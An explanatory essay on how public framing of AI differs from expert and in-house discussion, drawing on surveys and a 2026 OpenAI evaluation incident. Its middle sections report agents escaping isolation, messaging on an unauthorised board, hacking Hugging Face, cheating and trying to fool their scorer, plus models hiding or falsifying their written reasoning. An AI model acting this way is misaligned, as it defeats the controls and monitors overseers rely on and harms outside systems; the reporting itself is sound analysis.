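# How public framing of AI differs from expert discussion, and how it shapes what people understand of AI's capabilities and risks

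## What is a frame, and what are the public and expert debates about AI?

In communication research, framing means presenting an issue in a way that emphasizes some aspects over others. Artificial intelligence (AI) is easy to frame in conflicting ways. Many people use AI systems every day, but few can see how a company built or tested one, so much of what they believe about AI comes from other people's descriptions. Engineers at AI companies, outside researchers, journalists and politicians often describe the same system so differently that a listener could think they were discussing different systems.

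### What a frame contains

In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable). People frame things to promote a definition of a problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. An editor who used it would treat a civil war abroad as a problem, blame it on communist rebels, condemn their actions as atheistic aggression and recommend American support for the other side.

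Entman notes that one sentence can serve several of the four functions of framing, that many sentences serve none, and that a frame in a given text may lack some of them. What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. He observes that before the Gulf War, American leaders debated whether to attack Iraq soon or to try sanctions first and probably go to war later. They tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Journalists, by their usual standards, did not consider such views newsworthy, and the idea could win few supporters.

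A frame is also more than a topic. "AI and jobs" is a topic. "Companies are using AI to cut their wage bills, and governments should tax them for it" is a frame, because it includes a problem, a culprit and a remedy. In *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) complains that some scholars claim to have found frames in technology news and then list topics. She also cites three other communication scholars, Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar, who consider definitions that rest on salience "too loose to have practical value". In response, she uses criteria from earlier work, which require a frame to have identifiable wording, appear commonly in journalism, be easy to tell from other frames and be recognisable to people besides the researcher who proposed it. Those criteria exclude imaginary frames, but they do less to address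 the problem that people who select different facts also pass on different information.

### Wording, emphasis and attention

Equivalence framing avoids that difficulty because it changes the wording but not the facts. In an experiment that Entman recounts, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average outcome. When they said instead that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22% chose it.

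AI test results can be framed in the same way. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The benchmark ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post by ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model before July 2026. This wording emphasizes the models' limits. A journalist could emphasize their achievements just as accurately by reporting that they had between them solved the other 700 tasks, or 78% of the total.

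Emphasis framing is a looser kind of framing, in which the writer stresses one set of facts or values over another. Entman cites survey research in which most of the American public supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Most disputes over AI involve emphasis framing, which makes them harder to interpret. Someone who thinks worse of a company after reading about its mistakes may be responding to the article's slant, or may just have learned about the mistakes. When people change their minds after only the wording changes, that is clearer evidence of a framing effect, meaning a change in opinion caused by the presentation itself. Experiments are needed to determine whether descriptions of AI have such effects.

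Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important. If an evening news program leads with AI every night for a month, its viewers may rank AI higher among national concerns without changing their views on what should be done about it.

### Where people discuss AI

In-house discussion is what the staff of AI companies say to one another about their systems, mostly in meetings, messages and documents that outsiders never see. Staff can consult direct evidence, including results from unreleased models, training records, and transcripts of what a model did and the reasoning it wrote down. Many of these conversations concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, some of which companies do not release. What some staff know may not reach the rest of the company. OpenAI disclosed that in late May 2026 one of its teams had seen an AI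 agent (a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself) using an improvised message board, and had also seen cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board.

Expert discussion takes place among researchers and other specialists, inside and outside the AI companies, who write papers, reports and forum posts largely for one another and for officials. They give weight to a claim when its author shows the method and others can check the result. Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks and from the time horizon, a measure developed by the nonprofit evaluator METR. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a four-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours,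 though the model itself may need only minutes. *Landmark new METR report*, a page from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls METR's graph of time horizons "the single most watched measure of AI progress".

Outside experts depend on the companies for access to anything unreleased. METR wants independent investigators of serious AI misbehaviour to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

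The public debate about AI takes place in the news, in politics and among people who do not work on AI. Journalists, politicians and company spokespeople address readers, voters and customers, and usually rely on evidence a reporter can quote, such as a press release, an expert's remark or a court filing. Ordinary users add their own experience with chatbots. When a company holds the important evidence, people outside it have to wait for the company to release it. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the July incident, its president, Greg Brockman, dodged reporters' questions by saying the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

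### One incident, four accounts

That incident began while OpenAI was internally testing the hacking skills of several of its models. Without any human telling them to, the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

Competing descriptions of the incident appeared at once. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) used the phrase "security incident during model evaluation" in the heading of its first statement. The next day, DW published Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), and Fortune published *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). These phrases differ in meaning, whereas "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same outcome. "Security incident" leaves the cause open, "went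 rogue" places it in the model, and "warning shot" implies that somebody should act before the next incident. OpenAI itself adopted "warning shot" five weeks later.

Four fuller accounts followed. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August. Greenblatt (2026) gives the main results in a summary under the same title. OpenAI published its "warning shot" post the same day. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*; Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The fourth account is *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still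 Cause Harm*, by the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport; superintelligence here means AI too capable for people to control.

| Account | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues, as Greenblatt summarises them | About 1,200 agents in separate test environments helped one another cheat; 700 joined the attack | Most often, agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked so as to trick it | None on OpenAI's safeguards; praise for opening its records | None; METR had separately proposed independent investigations |
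| OpenAI | Without proper safeguards, capable agents can now evade controls and take dangerous actions | Misaligned behaviour that training encouraged, and safeguards missing from internal tests | The incident "should never have occurred" | Stronger isolation, monitoring and training, by OpenAI and other developers |
| California | OpenAI endangered and misled the public | A company culture that put growth ahead of safety | Deception and recklessness | Court orders, penalties, surrender of profits |
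| Newport | Reckless experiments with a fairly common technology | The pursuit of superintelligence | Negligence | Ordinary research safety rules, with outside intervention to secure them |

The gaps in the first row exist because OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the study to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The study therefore did not cover how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. METR had published its own proposal for investigating such incidents a month earlier, on 28 July. Someone who read only the investigators' findings would learn a great deal about the agents but little about whether anyone at OpenAI was at fault. This omission frames the incident, even if nobody intended it to.

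The other three accounts agree on more of the basic facts than their tone suggests. OpenAI, California and Newport all describe agents running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI and California also agree that there were early signs of trouble. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them should have triggered an earlier response, while California alleges that the company ignored obvious ones. OpenAI placed its concession well down a long post, but Axios made the same point the headline of its report on the company's technical findings, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

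They disagree about why OpenAI was running the test. The company says it wanted to find out what its models could do and what safeguards they would need before release. Newport believes that its staff were desperate for progress on a hacking test they saw as a milestone on the way to superintelligence, a view based partly on conversations with unnamed people connected to the companies. California has yet to prove its claim about growth. The best evidence on this point would be inside OpenAI, but the state complains that the company answered its subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", redacted messages and a little public information.

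They also disagree about whether the fault lies with one company or with the technology. In the press release *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, from the California Attorney General's Office (2026), the danger comes from "OpenAI’s unsafe experiments". A spokesperson for the company replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Evidence from METR supports the company's view, as it had already documented 44 incidents, across several leading developers, in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Evidence from OpenAI supports the state's view. The company found after the event that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT, protections it had left off. OpenAI's reply could also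 help the state, because foreseeability is part of the state's case and OpenAI could have foreseen a problem that every lab knows about.

Newport's comparison to a fleet of experimental self-driving cars let loose on a motorway captures the missing safeguards well. It is less convincing on the technology, which he describes as relatively common and used by millions of software developers. He writes that OpenAI added dangerous features, yet the agents in the attack devised their own communication channel and found previously unknown software flaws. An unreleased model did most of this. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, did roughly 5%.

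Some of the change in public accounts over the summer came from new information rather than reframing. Journalists had reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Investigators found that the agents had worked out how to generate answers before the attack, and that most of those who joined it wanted to learn about the automatic scorer, which they wrongly expected to reject answers obtained by cheating. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledged that its author had been making the same error as other journalists since July. For people who hope to supervise AI with automatic checks, an attempt to deceive the scorer is more worrying than the theft of an answer key, which is a familiar kind of cheating. They could not have known about this attempt until OpenAI let outsiders read the transcripts.

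People who accept the corrected facts still draw opposite conclusions from them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in a personal post that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", a judgement that goes well beyond the report's findings. She expects that within six months frontier agents will probably be able to run hidden copies of themselves inside an AI company. Newport sees the same attack as a sign of "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", because he thinks superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is many technical innovations away. They disagree mostly about what later models will be able to do, but also about what had already happened at OpenAI, where agents gained full control of a research cluster in the days after 13 July. The investigators did not examine that episode, and outsiders have had to rely on the company's description.

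## How far apart are experts and the public?

Experts and the public may disagree about what AI can do now, what it will do later, or whether its effects will be good. Journalists sometimes confuse these questions. After the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that the public was more pessimistic about AI than experts were, the Seattle broadcaster KIRO 7 listed some of the industry's boldest predictions, including a cure for cancer and machines that match human thinking, and reported that "Everyday Americans aren't buying the hype". But Pew had mostly asked whether AI's effects would be good, and someone who expects machines to match human thinking may dread it. The public was more inclined than the experts to expect that AI would come to think on its own. About 40% of US adults thought it would within 20 years, while 48% of the experts thought this unlikely.

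### What AI can do now

Experts and the public seem to disagree least about what AI can do now. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey in which Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff. The survey asked when AI could match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can already do, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the survey.

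The public rates AI's abilities fairly highly. For the Anthropic Public Record, a separate survey series, YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Across 14 workplace tasks, the share of respondents who rated AI as good as humans or better ranged from 44% for service and support to 75% for research (Anthropic, 2026). Much of the public can now draw on experience with AI. In May 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

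Anthropic did not check anyone's answers against test results, so agreement does not show that the answers were accurate. The questions were also about what AI can achieve rather than how it works. Someone could correctly judge that a chatbot writes good emails and still be quite mistaken about how it produces them.

Staff and the public differ more over how much AI helps them personally. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% told Anthropic that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of staff. A tool that saves a programmer a day may save a shop manager ten minutes, so both groups may be describing their own work correctly.

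### What AI will do by 2030

The forecasts diverge much more. In the Anthropic survey, 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. On average, according to Park, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work, and US workers expected 28%.

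Everyone who answered the Nobel question was judging the same thing, so a split this wide means that many people on one side will turn out to be wrong. On the question about work, each person answered about their own job, so a nurse who says 20% and a software engineer who says 80% do not contradict each other. Some of the difference between 75% and 28% must therefore come from the kinds of work people do. Comparing Anthropic's engineers with engineers at other companies would better show the effect of working at an AI lab.

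The public percentages leave out people who answered "don't know", who made up 12% to 21% of respondents depending on the question. If the Nobel question fell within that range, only 31% to 34% of all the adults asked said they expected such a discovery. Staff had no "don't know" option, although they could skip questions. The public sample came from an online panel that people choose to join, which excludes adults who do not use the internet. Anthropic did not weight the staff answers to match its workforce.

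The researchers also entered each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model. The median US adult's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. The economy would double in about thirteen years at 5.4% annual growth and in under four and a half at 17.1%. These rates depend on the model, since respondents did not supply growth rates themselves. Beliefs about how much time AI saves account for more of the gap than any other factor.

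The two groups were more alike on unemployment. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues infer that staff and the public differ more in what they expect of AI than in how they think the labour market works. *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, a newsletter article by CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), goes further and calls the reasoning on both sides "completely identical". The survey cannot support that claim, because the similar correlations it found could also arise if pessimistic people in both groups answered both questions gloomily.

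Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it sells AI and gains if customers and investors believe that the people closest to the technology have seen what is coming. Its staff's careers, and often their money, depend on the same belief. However, an outside firm, Morning Consult, polled the public, and two of the five authors are university economists, though one of them, Anton Korinek, also sits on the company's economic advisory council. The authors repeat that staff answers are not company forecasts. The 91% is probably a fair measure of what Anthropic's staff believe, but it is much weaker evidence about 2030 itself. Staff may expect fast progress because they work with AI all day, or because people who already expect it apply to work there.

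Experts from outside any single company also tend to expect faster progress than the public, by smaller margins. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts from AI experts and the public on dated, measurable questions. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics about AI, reports the results. The public's forecasts matched the experts' on 9% of questions about capabilities, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. For example, experts predicted that AI would score 25 percentage points higher on a benchmark of complex mathematics in 2030 than the public did. The public made higher forecasts than the experts on some questions, such as how much electricity AI will use.

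The highlights in the chapter's PDF mistakenly exaggerate one of these gaps. They give the experts' forecast as generative AI assisting 80% of US work hours by 2030, compared with the public's 10%. The body of the chapter and Stanford HAI's web version both give the experts' figure as 18%, which makes the gap 8 percentage points rather than 70.

### Whether the effects will be good

The best-known comparison of expert and public attitudes is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October of that year. It asked both groups about the next 20 years.

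| What respondents expected from AI | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on the United States | 17% | 56% |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| Positive effect on the economy | 21% | 69% |
| Positive effect on medical care | 44% | 84% |
| Positive effect on school education | 24% | 61% |
| Positive effect on personal relationships | 7% | 22% |
| Positive effect on the news people get | 10% | 18% |
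| Positive effect on elections | 9% | 11% |
| Fewer jobs in the United States | 64% | 39% |
| Major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |

More experts than members of the public expected AI to harm elections (61% compared with 50%). They agreed about some occupations. In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers and about 60% expected fewer for journalists.

Pew could survey a random sample of the public because it recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random. No comparable list of AI experts exists, so Pew defined them as people living in the United States who had written for or presented at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024 and who said their work related to AI. That definition includes many company researchers and academics, but it probably misses most of the economists, lawyers and sociologists who study how AI affects people but do not attend such conferences. Pew usually writes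 "AI experts surveyed" in its own text, but others tend to drop that qualification when they quote the numbers.

The experts were also mostly men, which raised their average. Among male experts, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. The overall figure of 56% implies that roughly three-quarters of the experts were men. If the sample had included equal numbers of men and women, and each group's views were unchanged, the average would have been about 50%, and the gap with the public about 33 percentage points instead of 39.

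The largest difference, 73% of experts against 23% of the public, is over AI's effect on how people do their jobs, not on the number of jobs. An expert can believe both that AI will make work better and that fewer people will be doing it. Some evidently did, since 39% of the experts expected fewer jobs. Stanford HAI's PDF loses this distinction by shortening the finding to a 50-point gap "on jobs alone", but the web version restores Pew's wording.

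The PDF's headline on this survey is also too strong in presenting damage to elections and personal relationships as almost the only points on which experts and the public agree. Experts were three times as likely as the public to expect a good effect on relationships, and the two groups were closer on news, which the headline leaves out. According to the chapter, the public is also generally more likely to expect job losses across occupations, but Pew's figures are more mixed. The public was more pessimistic about teachers and doctors, while experts were more pessimistic about lawyers (38% against 23%) and far more pessimistic about truck drivers (62% against 33%).

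Pew also asked whether people felt more excited or more concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. According to the technology news site eWeek, 47% of experts and 11% of the public were more excited. The experts' 56% should be compared with the public's 17% rather than this 11%, which comes from a different question.

This survey cannot show whether the gap is widening, because Pew questioned each group only once. To find a trend, Pew would have to ask the same questions again, with experts chosen in the same way. Stanford HAI writes that the LEAP forecasts contain "even wider gaps", but that compares different questions rather than different years, and the units do not match. An 8-point difference in the predicted share of work hours cannot be ranked against a 50-point difference in the share of people who feel positive. The nearest thing to a repeated measurement comes from Anthropic's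 survey. When Morning Consult put the same questions to 7,613 US adults in September 2026, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, towards the staff's view.

Pew also measured the gap only in the United States, where the public is unusually wary of AI. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country and far below the average of 54%. Across all 30 countries, 59% of respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. The gap between experts and the public may be much smaller in optimistic countries such as China and Indonesia.

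The Public Record survey gives mixed evidence on whether the American public's pessimism about AI comes from ignorance and would fade with experience. Of people who use AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who do not use AI at all. Anthropic suggests that experience may give people useful skills or reveal AI's limits, but also notes that the heaviest users tend to be early adopters, who probably started out more optimistic. The share of people worried about job losses was nearly 10 percentage points higher among those with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high-school education or less. Even for the tasks they thought AI did best, such as research and data analysis, nearly half of respondents wanted no AI involvement in their own work.

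The same people also have both hopes and fears about AI. In that survey, 48% of respondents included curing diseases when asked to pick their top three hopes from a list of 17. Given a list of 20 possible harms, 64% said they worried about job losses, 56% about becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Independent experts were trusted most, at 43%. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these results, which leave it poorly placed to claim that its staff know better.

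### How experts differ among themselves

The experts in these comparisons hold a wide range of opinions. Of those Pew surveyed, 39% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, 33% expected little difference and 19% expected more jobs. Experts at private companies were somewhat more likely than those at universities to think AI would be good for the country (63% against 55%), but the difference between men and women was larger.

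LEAP's experts disagree with each other as much as they do with the public. The median expert expected AI to assist 18% of US work hours by 2030, but a quarter of the experts predicted over 30% and a tenth predicted over 40%. The median expert was closer to the public's 10% than to the top tenth of experts. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 75% when asked how much of their own work AI *could* do, but LEAP asked how much work AI would assist.

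Even people at the same company emphasize different things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned repeatedly about job losses. In July 2026 the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, describes the two positions as in sharp tension, but they are compatible if Amodei is talking about the future and McCrory about the past. McCrory also co-wrote *The AI expectations gap*.

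*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case for expecting slower change. The case centres on the difference between what AI could do and what people will do with it. The paper compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies, but over decades and under human control. It distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Researchers can improve a method in months, but a hospital that wants to rely on it has to test it, retrain staff, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. These steps take longest where mistakes are most dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect good test scores to come well before economic effects. They doubt that superintelligence is a useful way to think about the future, and they favour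 policies that make society more resilient over drastic attempts to prevent one imagined catastrophe.

Their argument is strongest on jobs and growth. It would explain why McCrory found so little effect on unemployment while models improved so quickly. One serious objection is that the delay may be shorter for AI than it was for electric motors, because AI agents can do some of the work of putting AI to use, whereas people had to redesign factories for motors. Another is that some harms can occur before adoption. For example, an unreleased model did most of the work in the July attack on Hugging Face.

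### Who has been right so far?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd has long been more bullish on AI than most, so the conclusion supports his existing view, but he reports that he was too cautious himself. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

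The public beat the experts on at least one question, giving a higher probability that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with Claude. A single success may owe less to insight than to luck or a vaguer idea of how hard these problems are. On the whole, people close to the technology have predicted its capabilities better than people far from it, and anyone who dismissed the companies' forecasts as sales talk would have predicted poorly over this period.

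The revenue figure is also some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since customers adopted AI faster than most forecasters expected. But $100 billion is only about a third of one percent of annual US GDP, and much of the revenue came from other countries. Revenue of that size is compatible with AI taking decades to change most workplaces.

A good record of forecasting AI capabilities is weaker evidence of good judgment about risk. To estimate the danger from a more capable model, a forecaster also has to judge how it will behave, whether its safeguards will hold and how quickly people will respond when they fail. Benchmarks and revenue totals measure none of these. Pew's experts were less likely than the public to expect major harm, but if they resembled the experts Todd scored, they formed that view while expecting AI to be less capable than it turned out to be. Some may have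 become more worried since, and others may have been reassured by fast progress without a catastrophe. Finding out would require a new survey. Most of Pew's questions also concern the 2040s, so 18 months of results can do little to settle them.

People can also agree on a forecast and want different things. Berkowitz's *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (2026) reports that more than 7,300 US adults surveyed in October expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs. Their overall sentiment was 42 on a scale from 0 to 100. *AI at Work* (2026), a survey by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and Ipsos, suggests one reason. Among American workers, 51% thought that AI at work would benefit only or mostly owners and executives, and 6% thought that most or all of the benefits would go to workers. Someone who expects growth without new jobs, and expects owners and executives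 to benefit most, may have an accurate idea of what AI can do. Frequent use does not seem to remove the wish for government involvement. In the Public Record survey, 74% of people who used AI every day both at work and at home wanted the government involved in its development and regulation, compared with 71% of Americans as a whole.

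## Why does discussion inside AI companies differ from the public debate?

Anthropic's staff were more than twice as likely as the public to expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. People inside AI companies think and talk about the technology so differently for several reasons. Some, such as seeing new models early, would apply even if everyone spoke freely, while others, such as confidentiality rules, limit what people can say.

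### Seeing the models first

AI company staff and the public are often talking about different models. Labs work with a new model for weeks before the public sees it, and have early training data on later models months in advance, as VandeHei and Allen point out in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (2026). For example, an engineer who calls AI frightening in October may mean a model that customers first try in December, or one that the company never releases.

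By late 2026, some of the people working on the newest models were afraid of them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Researchers have usually supervised a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but according to the sources, some of the most advanced models hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story". Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal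 does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay its releases.

Readers cannot tell how common these fears are, because Mills's sources are anonymous, some of them work elsewhere, and Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees. The sources' claims about the models' power are easier to believe, because some of that power has become visible. Unreleased models helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and the public learned they could do these things only afterward.

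### Working with AI all day

Staff also use AI in a way few other people do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents directed by employees ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. These ratios exclude agents that run without an employee directing them, as 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese account, notes.

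The 6-to-1 ratio of agent hours to staff hours is better evidence of what staff spend their days looking at than of how much of the work agents did, because an hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. Even in non-technical jobs, employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff spent 22% of their time managing agents, up from 10%, and engineers were making about five times as many changes to the company's code as in December 2025. People who work like this probably notice within days when a new model is better than the last.

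VandeHei and Allen contrast the Anthropic employee with an ordinary mid-career manager, who has little time to experiment, uses AI mostly as a search engine and for writing better emails, and does not understand the hype. The manager is a columnist's sketch, not a survey result, but it suggests why people who use AI often may still see it differently. If last year's model already wrote a good email, this year's cannot write a much better one, so the manager will see little progress even in a year when agents became able to do a programmer's work for a day.

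Heavy use can mislead people too. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that the adopters then wrote much more code. As the researchers acknowledge, the engineers did not start at random times, so some may have adopted agents when they had a lot of code to write. Experience at a company that makes coding agents and hires people who like using them is also a poor guide to what the same agents would do for a school or a hospital.

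### Failure rates and thresholds

People who build AI mostly talk about training runs (the long computations that produce a model), evaluations (tests of what it can do or how it behaves) and failure rates. Other people ask what AI will do to their jobs or their children, and whether they can trust the company behind it. According to VandeHei and Allen, most of the American backlash against AI until September 2026 was about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres.

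A failure rate and a single case can give opposite impressions of the same facts. Suppose a model used to ignore a safety instruction in one conversation out of 1,000, and its developers have reduced this to one in 10,000. By their own measure, the model is ten times safer. But if customers hold ten million conversations a day, it still ignores the instruction in a thousand of them. A parent whose child was in one of those conversations will want to know what happened and who is responsible, which the rate doesn't show.

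In a letter to Congress, Anthropic described incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders as "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The distinction is useful to engineers because a badly configured test needs a different fix from a badly trained model. It matters much less to the people Claude hacked, and a legislator could easily read it as an excuse. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the line in a list of complaints against Anthropic, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints along with the reply from Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better.

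### What companies withhold

Even readers who have learned the vocabulary lack much of the evidence, because it is not public. In November 2026 METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

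According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to redact most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that something important is missing. They can still see one of the main measurements, the growth of Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR's best estimate is that these scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so someone with only that measurement could defend either a slight acceleration or almost a tripling.

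Anthropic also described the speed-up differently in public and in private. The public version of its August risk report described a significant gain from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's central estimate was just below two in a private version that METR read. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

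A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted study, argued that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

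AI companies keep some findings secret for security as well as commercial reasons. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. This secrecy is easier to defend than the redactions in METR's study, since a published method could help criminals before banks and governments had replaced the weak systems. The companies advised people to move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027.

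Outsiders had trouble judging how worried to be. Three days earlier the US National Security Agency (NSA) had called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on the same day the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, and that Reuters could not at first reconcile the two notices. Both could be true if the main danger is to information that must stay secret for years. Bitcoin owners found the risk even harder to judge, because the companies did not say whether the flaws affected the kind of mathematics bitcoin depends on. Bitcoin's price rose by about 3% after the announcement and fell back the same day.

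### The cost of speaking

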